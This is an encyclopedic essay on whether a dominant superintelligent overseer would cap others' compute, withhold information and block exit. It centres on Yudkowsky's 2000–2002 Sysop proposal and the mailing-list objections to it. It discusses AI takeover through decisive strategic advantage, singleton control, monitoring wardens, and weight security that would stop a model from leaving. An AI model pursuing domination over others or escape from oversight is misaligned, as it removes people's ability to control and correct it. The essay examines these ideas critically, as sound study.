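# Would a dominant superintelligence restrict the computing, information and movement of others?

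## What a dominant overseer is and what it could withhold

A superintelligence is an artificial agent far better than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Since about 2000, philosophers and AI researchers have argued over what would follow if one superintelligence became able to overrule every other agent within its reach, human or artificial. Such an agent is an overseer, whatever its motives. Some writers have proposed creating one. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Sysop" of around 2000 would have mediated all use of matter and blocked only violations of others' rights. The "night-watchman" proposals of 2025 and 2026 would limit an overseer to keeping the peace and preventing a short list of catastrophes. The worry about such proposals is that an agent strong enough to protect everyone could also restrict everyone and justify the restrictions as protection.

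A weaker superintelligence living under an overseer might ask for more hardware. The overseer could refuse to go above a fixed cap, because a larger mind might become able to start a war. If the weaker mind asked to read everything in the overseer's library, the overseer could withhold the works on weapons design, because one careless or hostile reader could kill billions. If it then asked to leave for an empty star system, the overseer could refuse that too, because the weaker mind could build the hardware and work out the missing knowledge there. These reasons may all be sound, but the weaker mind cannot easily tell, because an overseer that simply disliked rivals would have every incentive to give the same ones.

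### Superintelligence, singleton and decisive advantage

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1997) defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. The definition leaves open what such an intellect would run on and whether it would be conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects, and nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The definition has barely changed since. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks".

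*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005), a write-up of informal remarks published in 2002, uses the broader term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A friendly superintelligent machine, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic could fill the role. So could a moral code, if enough agents followed it and penalized the rest for not doing so.

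A singleton need not be a tyranny, since it could contain many different agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and elected representatives could set its policy. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions and otherwise be almost undetectable in daily life. Bostrom warns against assuming that it would share the habits of large human bureaucracies, such as micromanaging and expanding their own powers. An overseer with worldwide reach is one kind of singleton, but the term doesn't specify how much such an overseer would interfere.

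The alternative is a multipolar world, in which several agents hold comparable power and none can overrule the rest. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, says such a world might arise by itself or people might choose it for safety. It names the economist Robin Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that a multipolar outcome is more likely. Today's world is multipolar, though *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how AI might concentrate power, calls this arrangement potentially unstable.

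A singleton could arise from a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead in power large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, an earlier guide in the same series, quotes Bostrom's definition, "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". Such a lead need not produce a singleton, since its holder might decline to use it. The lead might also never arise. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who contributed a dissent to the guide, pointed out that new technologies usually spread, and that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Grace adds that AI systems could together far exceed humanity and still give nobody a decisive advantage, if different parties controlled the copies.

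Recent writing often gives the advantage to a state that holds superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a school of thought on which the winner of an AI race could forcibly stop every other AI programme, by threat or by attack. The fear of abuse also applies to humans who control a superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls fear of enduring totalitarian rule reasonable, because superintelligence could be used to coerce and manipulate people, and notes that an American monopoly could empower dictators in the United States too.

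### Why compute matters to a digital mind

Compute means the hardware, energy and running time available for computation. A person who loses access to computers can still think, but a digital mind, which runs as software, needs compute to think at all, just as a person needs a brain and a metabolism.

Speed is the plainest effect. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, compare computer clock speeds, in the gigahertz, with the firing rates of human neurons, which are millions of times lower. They conclude that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. Up to speeds well above the human one, doubling the speed should take roughly double the hardware. Copies cost hardware too. If one copy at human speed needs an amount *h*, then a mind with a budget *H* can run *n* copies at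 *s* times human speed as long as

*n* × *s* × *h* ≤ *H*.

With a budget of 1,000*h*, the mind can live a thousand subjective years in one calendar year, run a thousand copies of itself at a human pace, or do something in between. If an overseer cuts that budget to a thousandth, the mind has enough to run one copy at a human pace. If the overseer cuts the original budget to a millionth, and the software can still run that slowly, the mind gets less than nine hours of experience a year.

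A slowed mind would see the world speed up and would not feel slow itself. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so that the same computation produces the same experience whether it takes an hour or a century. The slowed mind's rivals could settle every matter that concerned it between one of its thoughts and the next. For practical purposes it would be confined, even without physical barriers.

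A mind cannot run if the overseer caps its memory and processing below some minimum. If the overseer saves the mind's state, the closest human comparison may be a coma, and a later restart could count as survival. If the overseer erases the state, or keeps it but never restarts the mind, the cap has killed the mind.

Market competition could also take compute away from digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if people keep building digital minds for as long as each new one pays for itself, wages could fall towards "machine subsistence", the bare cost of running. Hardware owners would then have a reason to replace "obsolete" minds with newer editions, which takes moments, whereas raising a human replacement takes years. Even a mind with no cap on its compute can lose all of it to another that pays more. Under those conditions, an overseer that rationed compute might guarantee a minimum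 for weak minds as well as limit strong ones.

Compute also gives its holder power over others, so capping it can protect them. Hendrycks and colleagues expect national power to depend on how capable a country's AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. Humans already propose caps for this reason. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) calls for hard limits on the computation used to train and run AI, enforced by law and by security features in the chips, so that AI becomes neither too powerful nor too fast. An overseer that capped a weaker mind's compute would be applying the same reasoning from the stronger position.

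### How limits on compute, information and exit support each other

The other two things an overseer could withhold are information and exit. It could bar an agent from all knowledge of a given kind or only from the dangerous parts. Exit means leaving the overseer's reach for good, by physical travel or by running on hardware the overseer does not control.

A digital mind could leave without a spacecraft, by being transmitted to a suitable computer elsewhere. Bostrom and Shulman think that such "teleportation" can satisfy a mind's interest in its own survival. Whoever controls the networks and computers could therefore prevent a mind from leaving. Today, Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to keep the weights of advanced models, the learned numbers that make up the software, out of the hands of rogue actors. The same security measures would also prevent a model from leaving.

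None of these limits works well alone. If an overseer withholds information but leaves compute unlimited, other agents may work out what it withheld. If it caps compute but lets agents leave, they can build their own computers elsewhere. A ban on leaving is hard to enforce against an agent that thinks faster than its guards or knows the flaws in their security. So an overseer with a good reason for one restriction soon finds a reason for the next, which is why the weaker superintelligence in the opening case was refused three times.

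A tight limit on compute can also reduce the need for surveillance. In the discussion under Grace's guide, one commenter objected that a dominant AI would struggle to clear all matter of small rival AIs, which might hide in some niche or flee at nearly the speed of light. Another, Sebastian Hagen, replied that a ruling AI could let other AIs exist and run their own affairs under "a predictable ceiling" on their power. If it also built and maintained all the computing hardware, and everyone else ran on that hardware as programs with no direct power to alter the physical world, it would not have to watch every piece of matter for hidden computation. This scheme works only while nobody has a computer outside it, so it depends heavily on controlling who can leave.

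An overseer could instead allow others more hardware in exchange for inspecting it, if the inspection worked. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society will need to monitor privately owned computers, partly because someone could create, imprison or murder a digital mind inside one without anybody noticing. They suggest that the inspector could itself be a digital mind. It would have full access to the machine, report whether it found a crime, and then discard its memory of everything else. They also warn that wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide, so the risk of allowing more hardware is uncertain.

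### Whom an overseer might restrict

Humans would feel a cap on compute only indirectly, through the AI systems they could no longer run. Limits on knowledge and travel would affect them much as censorship and closed borders do now. Bostrom's account of the singleton shows why being able to leave matters. When a state goes bad today, some of its people can emigrate, other states may intervene, and more successful societies offer a model for reform. He notes that these safeguards would not operate in a bad singleton, although a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within itself.

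Uploaded minds, people whose brains someone has scanned and now runs as software, are open to every restriction at once. They may have a human's memories and claims, but their lives depend on someone else's hardware. Other AIs are equally exposed. They range from modest programs to near-equals of the overseer. The overseer has most reason to fear the near-equals, so a case for restricting one of them does little to justify restricting a human or a modest program.

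### Three questions that the debate often mixes

People who ask whether an overseer would restrict others may be asking about its motives, its circumstances, or its right to do so, and these questions can have different answers.

*Paths to singleton* argues that any established singleton would have both the incentive and the ability to suppress the creation of similarly powerful agents. It also explains why digital minds might be more attractive targets for conquest than people. Strong humans mostly trade with weak ones because conquest takes a lot of resources and because the most valuable thing the weak own is often their own skill, which the conqueror destroys by killing or enslaving them. An AI could copy itself onto captured hardware and lose much less. Potential victims might deter it by policing together, or by rigging their hardware to become useless when seized. But most of the essay's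 conclusion about motive comes from its starting assumption that every agent tries to gather resources and remove threats to its goals. Hagen held that an agent could keep ultimate power while caring entirely about others, and use the power only to enforce a few rules, such as a ban on murder. Which description fits a given overseer depends on its goals, which are not part of the definition of "overseer".

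An overseer that wanted nothing for itself might still have to restrict others. Hendrycks and colleagues describe states as competing out of a need for security, without any desire for dominance. A dominant overseer has no peers to fear, so the pressure on it would come from weaker minds. If a small mind with modest hardware could destroy a city and no defence could stop it, even a reluctant overseer would have to limit hardware, knowledge or movement. If defence were easy, it could leave all three unrestricted. The need for restrictions may also change with time. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that extra restrictions on AI may be necessary during a critical period, until law enforcement can defend against misaligned AIs, whose goals conflict with those of the people around them. Necessity would no longer justify a restriction once the danger it was meant for had passed.

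A protective justification defends a restriction as a way to prevent harm to the restricted agents or to third parties. Even if the restriction is necessary for that purpose, this leaves open whether the overseer has the right to impose it. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) collects the main obstacles from political philosophy. David Estlund's "expert/boss fallacy" is the mistake of inferring a right to rule from superior knowledge. Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of any agent's capacity for arbitrary interference, so even a perfectly kind superintelligent governor dominates people who have no effective way to contest its decisions. On Joseph Raz's narrower account, authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. But those people must be able to judge the authority's record for themselves, and Rost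 doubts that humans could do so for a superintelligence. A weaker superintelligence might judge the record better than a human could, unless the overseer has withheld it.

These objections apply most strongly to unchecked power, and some limits look easier to defend. Shulman and Bostrom propose asking whether people would accept the same rule for humans with the same abilities. If anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, societies would surely limit the practice, perhaps by making parents post a bond for each child's needs. A limit on copying minds may therefore be acceptable, but a cap that stops an existing mind from running at all is much harder to defend as the same kind of rule.

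Even when a restriction is justified, those restricted may be owed compensation. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that society may owe it to misaligned AIs that it restricts for public safety, and that the case is strongest when payment can wait until the danger has passed. Someone would then have to keep a copy of the restricted AI so that it can be compensated later.

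## 2000–2001: the Sysop proposal and the dispute over leaving it

Around 2000, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped to use technology to overcome human limits, argued over whether a benevolent overseer would make anyone less free. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought it would not have to. He called the overseer he proposed a Sysop, after the system operator who runs a shared computer. By 2001 he was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

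Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, gives an early version of the case for a Sysop. Suppose a thousand people each want to become a "Power", a mind far beyond the human level. If they all upgrade themselves and fight, each has a 0.1% chance of winning. A trusted "Sysop Mind" might have only a 30% chance of working, but that is 300 times higher. A list member writing as "sayke" preferred to flee to Alpha Centauri. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can outrun a Power, and that even the Andromeda galaxy would not be far enough.

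Both percentages are guesses, and the comparison holds only if the thousand would-be Powers have to fight. Sayke suggested that they might reach a stalemate instead, or all go somewhere else. Yudkowsky answered that the Sysop could in that case set everyone free with a clear conscience.

### How the Sysop would work

A year later Robert Bradbury, another member of the list, asked how anyone could enforce rules about what others do with their "computronium" (matter arranged for computing). In *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, Bradbury (2001) argued that an inspector would have to take every device apart atom by atom, so any rules would have to be voluntary.

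Yudkowsky replied in the same thread with an idea from programming. Each citizen owns some computing matter but controls it through an interface that the Sysop runs. The Sysop checks whether each instruction would violate another citizen's rights. If it would, the owner gets an error and nothing happens. Otherwise, the matter carries out the instruction. An ordinary operating system similarly stops one program from overwriting another's memory. Nobody has to inspect the hardware, because every instruction to it passes through the interface.

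*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a book-length design study published that June, gives the fullest account of the proposal. Yudkowsky calls AI "Friendly" if it benefits humans and does not harm them. In his account, the first Friendly superintelligence would develop nanotechnology, become a Sysop or build one, and spread microscopic machines across the Earth. It would then offer each person a choice between staying on Earth and becoming software with a six-billionth share of the Solar System. People who disliked the feeling of interference might never notice the Sysop unless they tried to do something like turn some property into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house.

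The Sysop would place one limit on the use of compute to make new minds. A citizen who wanted to create another would have to give the new citizen a "Minimum Living Space", perhaps enough computing power to run at full speed for as long as the universe lasts. Without this rule, people could make themselves poor within seconds by copying themselves. Yudkowsky guessed in March 2001 that the Solar System held billions, if not quadrillions, of these units for every living person, so the rule would rarely stop anyone.

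Every conscious being would count as a citizen, including one created inside a simulation. Yudkowsky held that a mind's creator has no right to command it, or even to keep it in the simulation. The Sysop would therefore need to know which programs are conscious. When a list member asked how to detect consciousness, Yudkowsky said he did not know and would settle for whatever the Friendly AI came up with.

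### Why a benevolent superintelligence might choose this arrangement

*Creating Friendly AI* argues for a Sysop by criticizing Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Most of the novel's characters are software living in "polises", computers a few metres across that each hold trillions of minds or more. The polises coexist peacefully, and Yudkowsky objects that Egan never explains why. One aggressor is enough to start a war, and nobody knows whether attack or defence will take fewer resources once technology reaches its limits.

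Yudkowsky thinks that without a Sysop, an aggressive superintelligence can destroy its neighbours if attack is easier than defence. If defence is easier, a ruling class may take over a polis and create and torture trillions of minds, and nobody outside can break in to stop it. He calls this a "hell polis". Under a Sysop neither could happen, because every polis would run on the Sysop's operating system.

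He adds that a world of separate polises would probably not last even if it began well. If each new superintelligence founds its own polis, then creating them one after another is like turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. Suppose each newcomer has an independent probability *p* of being an aggressor. The chance that none of the first *n* is an aggressor is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* at 1%, the chance that every newcomer is well-behaved is about 37% after a hundred newcomers and below 1% after five hundred. The argument holds only if there are many newcomers and the earlier, well-behaved superintelligences cannot stop a bad one. It also applies to the Sysop, which could turn out bad for the same reasons. Its makers can put all their care into getting one superintelligence right, but if they fail, no other power is left to resist it.

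Yudkowsky did not want programmers to build the Sysop into a Friendly AI. *Creating Friendly AI* treats the Sysop as desirable only for its predicted results and says the AI should work out for itself whether to adopt it. If someone showed that hell polises and aggressors were not real problems, or that a Sysop would not help with them, he would no longer have a reason to expect one. He also lists claims that, if true, would favour many independent civilizations, including that no single entity can be trusted with power and that relying on just one civilization is unsafe.

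### The Standing Challenge

On 15 March 2001, half an hour after Yudkowsky described the interface, Gordon Worley objected to it in a new thread, *Sysop vs. Liberty* (Worley 2001). He complained that his own nanobots would build his computronium, but the Sysop would tell him that he could not use it as he liked. He blamed most of history's problems on people trying to control other people's resources. He thought anarchy would work well among superintelligences, because the usual objection to it is that people are too stupid and too slow. He would rather live free and risk destruction than live safely in a cage, though he thought either would be better than the present, which he called a cage with spikes pointing inwards.

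Yudkowsky answered with what he called his Standing Challenge, asking his critics to name "one concrete thing" that a person ought to be free to do but that the Sysop would forbid. He maintained that the arrangement involved no loss of freedom.

The challenge is hard to meet as worded, because the act has to be one that a person *should* be able to do. A justified prohibition therefore never counts against the Sysop. Yudkowsky also excluded intangible goods, such as having nanobots fully under one's own control, which was exactly what Worley wanted. Pettit counts the mere power to interfere as a loss of freedom, so on his account Worley had identified a real loss even if the Sysop never refused him anything.

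In *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*, Bradbury (2001) posed a deliberately ugly test case, asking about manufacturing a conscious girlfriend who would take herself apart after 24 hours and who had a built-in memory of agreeing to it. Yudkowsky replied, "Probably child abuse, but I'm not sure." He could imagine an acceptable version in which the consent was real, not just a built-in memory. If some woman on Earth concluded, without coercion or false beliefs, that she did not mind being copied, modified and erased to make another person a little happier, Bradbury could borrow a copy of her.

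Justin Corwin raised a case closer to ordinary research: he wanted to run a game theory experiment on simulated minds of roughly human intelligence. Most of them would get hurt, and at the end he would reclaim the matter they ran on, which would kill them. Yudkowsky asked how Corwin would like to discover that he was a model in somebody's imagination and so had no rights. The Sysop would not allow a simulation detailed enough to produce citizens, so Corwin would have to study the question more abstractly, which Yudkowsky did not expect to be a problem.

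Some facts about minds may be learnable only by running minds. Two days later, Bradbury (2001) objected in *Is Extropian-ism doomed?* that a world which never erases anyone will eventually run out of room for new experiments. Samantha Atkins replied that in that case the experiments should stop, because no goal of exploration justifies killing people who want to live. She also doubted that space would run out, because stored minds need not all run at once and would not notice the pauses. She thus accepted that the Sysop would forbid some research, but denied that anyone has a right to do it.

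A member called Emlyn made the more basic objection that nobody knew what a Sysop would forbid. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was how far one expected the Sysop to decide such cases correctly. This uncertainty considerably weakens the Standing Challenge. If Yudkowsky himself was unsure about Bradbury's companion, his critics could hardly be expected to find a clear case of a wrong decision, and their failure to find one was weak evidence that the Sysop would make no wrong decisions.

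### Whether anyone could leave

Corwin also asked why he couldn't "just run" from the Sysop's territory if it stopped his experiment. Yudkowsky replied that any starship would have to be made of matter from the Solar System, all of which would be "SysopMatter", which behaves normally until someone tries to harm another person without consent. Corwin himself would probably be made of it too, although Yudkowsky supposed that unmodified biological bodies could safely stay free of it. If Corwin built anything at Alpha Centauri, he would use SysopMatter tools, which would produce more SysopMatter.

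However far Corwin travelled, he would therefore remain in the overseer's territory, because every traveller would carry the overseer along and extend its territory on arrival. The possible exception for biological bodies would not help much, since a body cannot cross interstellar space without a ship.

Jim Fehlinger (2001) then asked directly about exit in *Re: Sysop vs. Liberty*. He started from the premise that the Sysop would need to out-think any group of its clients, so that no conspiracy could overthrow it. As the clients grew, it would have to keep growing too, perhaps forever. (How much computing this would take was debated the next year.) Over that time, it might change in a way nobody had foreseen. It would also be more rigid than its clients, because they could become whatever they liked while it had to remain their protector.

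Fehlinger's response to the Standing Challenge was to list some concrete things that a Sysop might or might not permit:

- One client creates a separate universe, takes direct control of its computing matter, and leaves the Sysop and everyone else behind irrevocably.
- Two friends leave together by the same route.
- All the clients decide unanimously to leave together and abandon the Sysop.

A client who leaves alone cannot hurt any existing person, but could still create victims. Yudkowsky (2000) had said in *Informed consent and the exoself* that copying yourself and torturing the copy violates informed consent, so even copies of the client would count. If two friends leave, each also gives up the Sysop's protection against the other, though both have agreed to that. If everyone leaves, nobody is left behind to protect. A Sysop that refused a unanimous request could no longer say it was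 serving its clients' wishes. It would have to appeal to people who did not exist yet, or to the chance that some of those leaving would later regret it.

In his reply to Fehlinger, Yudkowsky considered what would happen if the Sysop arrangement broke down. He wrote that nobody would have programmed the Sysop to rule for ever. It would be a Friendly superintelligence that had decided the arrangement was best, and under enough pressure it would decide otherwise and stop being a Sysop. Fehlinger could then leave in a lifeboat, "Sysop-free", if he wished. Torture and child abuse might return to the universe, but the scenario assumed that the alternative was extinction. Yudkowsky thought such a catastrophe totally implausible. He also said that a Friendly superintelligence would never adopt the arrangement if it proved unnecessary from the start.

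The message then quotes Fehlinger's three questions in full and ends with Yudkowsky's signature. He did not answer the questions about the single client, the friends or the unanimous vote. It was his third reply in about twenty minutes, just before midnight, so he may have run out of time. But his answer to Corwin and the condition he put on the lifeboat both suggest that nobody would leave the arrangement while it worked, and that the Sysop would judge whether it was working.

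### What the danger of tortured simulations proves

These posts justify refusing exit as a way to protect victims who do not yet exist. An agent with enough computing matter can create vast numbers of conscious minds and torture them. Once the agent is out of reach, others might never find the victims, and if defence is easy, nobody could rescue them anyway. The Sysop therefore has to prevent the harm before the agent leaves.

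Bradbury had given an example of this danger in the post that prompted the exchange. He said that he would go to a nearby brown dwarf, a dim failed star, and turn it into a land of simulated carnage, suffering and death. He saw no harm in this because he did not think the simulated people were real. The next day he wrote that creators have every right to fold up a simulated universe once they have no more use for it. Yudkowsky joked that Bradbury must therefore be a simulation himself, chosen because he was one of the few people who would agree to it. If Yudkowsky was right about simulated minds, a person with no cruel intentions could do enormous harm by wrongly believing that simulated people are not real, and screening travellers for malice would not catch that person.

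If someone shares Yudkowsky's view of simulated minds and only wants to live elsewhere, the case for stopping them has to rest on uncertainty about what they will do later. Suppose that one leaver in a million will eventually create a trillion victims. The average is then a million victims per leaver, and the Sysop could use that figure to refuse everybody, including the 999,999 who would never hurt anyone. But the same calculation would justify almost any restriction on almost anyone, because the imagined harm is so large that even a tiny probability is enough. It also gives a reason to let people leave. If there is one chance in a million that the Sysop itself goes wrong, all the minds in its territory are potential victims, and a ban on leaving ensures that nobody is outside to help them.

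A less restrictive overseer might set a condition on leaving instead of banning it. It could examine the traveller's mind before departure, but this would be a poor guide to what the traveller or their descendants might become over millions of years. It could allow a ship with only enough compute for one mind, but the traveller could build more on arrival. Hardware that blocks torture wherever it goes would be more reliable, and Yudkowsky described such hardware to Corwin. In this respect his scheme is quite a mild answer to the danger, because a harmless traveller in a SysopMatter ship could go anywhere and do whatever they wanted.

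The traveller would still be unable to get beyond the Sysop's power to change the rules. That would make no practical difference while the Sysop stayed exactly as Yudkowsky described it, but it would matter a great deal if the Sysop changed. Fehlinger's request was also tangible, unlike Worley's, because leaving for good is a specific act, and it is hard to say why a person who would harm nobody should not be able to do it. Refusing to let that person leave therefore takes away a freedom, contrary to the claim that none is lost. A defender can still argue that the loss is worth bearing to protect possible victims, but that is a different claim and needs its own defence.

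*Creating Friendly AI* comes close to accepting this. Among the considerations against a Sysop, Yudkowsky includes the possibility that the frustration of people who hate Sysops might outweigh the frustration of people in hell polises. He thought a nearly invisible Sysop would cause little frustration of this kind, but he would have had no reason to weigh it if nobody lost anything.

In December 2001 Jeff Bone argued on SL4, another mailing list for discussing superintelligence, that safety always trades off against liberty, and that "safe" is a subjective judgement which it may be dangerous to ask a Power to make (Bone 2001, *Re: Sysop yet again*). He was replying to Brian Atkins, who spoke for the Singularity Institute and had said that a Sysop facing a danger it could not remove would probably inform the people affected and let them decide what to do. On Atkins's account, citizens may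 risk their own lives, so only the danger to others could justify refusing to let them leave.

### Drift and the motives of chiefs

Yudkowsky thought that much of the hostility to the Sysop came from a mistake about minds. In a post to SL4 that he forwarded to the Extropians in December 2001, he argued that humans have a phobia of other minds. He considered the fear justified towards humans, who tend to interfere and to abuse power. But because our ancestors never met any other kind of mind, he argued, we extend the fear to all minds and picture a superintelligence as an extreme version of a tribal chief. *Creating Friendly AI* argues that the abuse of power is a complex behaviour that evolved because it benefited the abusers, and that it will not appear by itself in a designed mind.

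Yudkowsky illustrated the mistake with Worley's own alternative, the "Unix Scenario", in which the basic layer of reality enforces the same kind of rules without a conscious mind. People find this less threatening, he said, but they would be no safer, because a superintelligence with no wish to boss anyone around could be as reliable and impartial as a law of physics.

This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that an overseer must enjoy ruling. It depends on power corrupting only humans, and *Creating Friendly AI* acknowledges this by saying that a Friendly AI should race towards power only if that is true. But Fehlinger worried that even a guardian with no ambition could drift, through an unnoticed error or a slow change in how it understood its task. The comparison with physics is also weaker than it looks, because Yudkowsky had assured Fehlinger that the Sysop, unlike physical laws,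 would reconsider its role and give it up if the facts required. A Sysop able to reconsider might also change its conclusions for bad reasons.

*Creating Friendly AI* argues that a Friendly AI would not choose to become unfriendly, just as Gandhi did not choose to become evil, because the change would be bad by its present values. This offers little protection against a change in its values that the AI does not recognize. According to the same passage, once an AI stops wanting to be Friendly, "you've already lost". If so, the only safeguard against drift would be a few people living beyond the Sysop's reach, which SysopMatter would rule out.

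### "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked"

Yudkowsky publicly abandoned the Sysop Scenario on 6 December 2001. Bradbury had written that if one authority held all the power, people's progress would depend on the willingness of "overlords" to grant favours. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: The Politics of Dancing*, replied in capital letters that the scenario had nothing to do with the Singularity Institute or Friendly AI, and was just one possible outcome given certain assumptions. He regretted the name. He said that a substantial minority of people apparently could not hear the idea without imagining a tribal chief, and that he was no longer willing to fight that instinct. He concluded, "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked," and told readers to leave their picture of the future blank.

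He withdrew none of the arguments for it. In the same message, he wrote that a person who wanted to "go it alone" could do so under a Sysop, though he did not recommend it. The passage is about people who want to rewire their own minds without a superintelligence's help, and does not address leaving the Sysop's reach.

Six minutes later he forwarded the SL4 post about the fear of minds, which ends by explaining why the Sysop scenario was still useful. Unrestricted technology for everyone might turn out to be harmless, for reasons nobody yet understood, but if it turned out to be dangerous, the scenario showed that the problem had at least one conceivable solution. He called the scenario a prediction, not a decision, and left it to the first Friendly superintelligence to find out whether anything like it was needed.

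## 2001–2002: how much computing an overseer would consume

An overseer could leave everyone else short of compute without refusing any requests if monitoring them used most of the hardware. In March 2000 sayke called the need for resources "the least inscrutable thing" about an omniscient intelligence. A year later Fehlinger noted that a Sysop would have to keep growing to out-think its clients, but Yudkowsky's answer that night addressed only the danger of drift. The computing needed for oversight became a separate objection in August 2001.

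### The argument from complexity

In the thread "Sysops and enlightened despots", Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute argued that matter must at some point fall under someone's control, and asked what the stable state is "if not Sysop or total death". Anders Sandberg, then at the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, argued against this. The thread is easy to misread because its members quoted one another in layers, and Atkins's passage appears below the words "Reason wrote" (Reason was another list member).

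Sandberg (2001), in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, argued that enlightened despots rule badly because they need accurate information about everybody's preferences, which no human ruler can get. An AI could get it only by handling about as much information as the whole society processes. It would then be a sizeable part of that society, so it would have to analyse its own activity too. Whenever any other system became more complex, the AI would have to do the same to keep ahead. So either the AI would limit growth, or society would end up inside a system that "spends most of its resources monitoring itself".

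In both cases the citizens' compute is limited, either because the overseer sets a cap or because it has already used the compute they wanted. Neither case requires the overseer to want power, so the argument is about what it would be forced to do.

Atkins replied the same day that the Sysop would be more like the US Constitution, which prevents certain things without limiting what grows on top of it. He said it had to match only the intelligence, not the capacity, of the most complex single entity in its territory. It would evaluate each new thing once and store a "recipe" for dealing with it. If it could also place copies of itself around its territory, he expected its cost to be fairly stable, like that of electricity or government today.

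The two kinds of overseer would use vastly different amounts of computing. With six billion equal citizens, an overseer that processes as much as all of them together would use half of all computing. A central mind the size of one citizen would use about one part in six billion, plus whatever the local copies need. But stored recipes help only with situations that recur, and a society of inventive minds might keep producing new ones. Citizens can also cooperate, so an overseer that matches the cleverest of them might still lose to a thousand working together, as Fehlinger had recognized.

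Phil Goetz developed this last point in a later comment on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. He argued that AIs can probably combine their intelligence, even though three chimpanzee brains do not add up to a human one. An overseer would therefore need a majority of all computing matter to stop the others from uniting against it. Goetz supposed that the sizes of minds follow a power law and that the largest would naturally hold 20% to 50% of the total. If it also destroyed any rival that reached the second tier, its share would be about 70% to 90%.

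Goetz did not say which power law. If the *n*th-largest mind has a size proportional to 1/*n*ᵃ, the largest of a billion minds holds about 5% of the total when *a* is 1 and about 61% when *a* is 2, so the range of 20% to 50% depends on the exponent chosen. The demand for a majority also assumes that power depends on size. An overseer that runs everyone else's hardware has an advantage even if it isn't bigger than they are, as long as nobody finds a flaw in its controls.

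### Threats that nobody can identify in advance

Sandberg also objected that some threats may be undecidable, meaning that no finite computation can establish whether they are dangerous. An overseer would have to accept those risks or confine everyone to the small range of activities it could certify as safe. Atkins asked for an example, because he thought the Sysop could find out what anything does by simulating it, unless the thing was "bigger" than the Sysop.

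Sandberg was right about prediction. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever halt, and the same holds for whether it will ever take some particular harmful step. Simulating a program shows only what it has done so far. On a computer with finite memory the answer can be computed, but *n* bits of memory can be in 2ⁿ states, so the search may take too long to be practical.

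An overseer can avoid much of this problem by checking acts as they happen. An operating system blocks a forbidden write to memory without having to predict what the program will do later. Undecidability is therefore mainly a problem for an overseer that must approve whole plans in advance or stop a catastrophe whose early steps all look harmless.

Sandberg added that an overseer searching for threats might run into one itself, and that the disaster could then kill everyone because the overseer had not let people disperse. Atkins answered that the Sysop would warn everyone it could, which would help only those who still had time to escape and somewhere to go.

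The question of how much computing prediction would take came up again in December 2001, in the exchange on SL4 between Atkins and Jeff Bone. Bone argued that warning people of a disaster early enough would take fine-grained simulation, and that physics limits how accurate a simulation can be. Atkins guessed that a superintelligence could simulate the whole planet using "a very small chunk of the Earth". This may hold for earthquakes, since the position of each atom in a rock hardly matters. It is much less plausible for a planet of densely packed computers with minds running on them, because a single changed bit can alter what a mind does next.

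### Leitl's estimate of 90%

The only detailed estimate came in May 2002, in a thread on the Extropians list called "Post Singularity Earth". Eugen Leitl, a list member, expected the future to belong to a breeding population of competing minds. A message of 12 May quotes him describing mature solar systems in which "all the atoms are caught up in a food web". Two days later Leitl called singleton scenarios "unphysical". He thought most designs for a singleton would fail, most of the others would explode into something hostile, and the few that lasted would stagnate.

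Wei Dai, a computer engineer, replied with four possible outcomes: a singleton, a "happy family" of superintelligences friendly to one another, violent competition, and competition that stays peaceful because, for example, defence is much easier than attack. Dai had seen no convincing argument that any of them was the most likely. When Dai offered to discuss how a Sysop should divide resources among its users, Leitl recommended first making a rough estimate of what the Sysop itself would use. "Show me the numbers," Yudkowsky answered. He had declared the Sysop Scenario junked five months earlier, but he still defended the idea, now usually calling it an "intelligent substrate".

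Leitl (2002) obliged on 20 May in *Re: Post Singularity Earth*, with an estimate he called "semiquantitative" and off the cuff. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A mature civilization uses every atom and every joule, so whatever the overseer consumes comes out of somebody's share.
2. The overseer must classify everyone's behaviour as friendly or unfriendly and correct it where necessary. It has to do this in real time, about a million times faster than human real time.
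3. It therefore probably needs a separate warden for each agent. Slowing the agents down to gain time would carry penalties of its own.
4. Each warden must be considerably smarter than the smartest agent around, because otherwise an agent could outwit it.
5. The consequences of an act may take seconds, minutes or years to appear, and nobody can reverse them. Each warden therefore needs a model of the entire world in which to sample what an act might lead to.
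6. Light takes minutes or hours to cross even a moderately sized civilization, so the wardens can never all share the same up-to-date picture. The attempt to keep them in step would use a considerable fraction of all communications.

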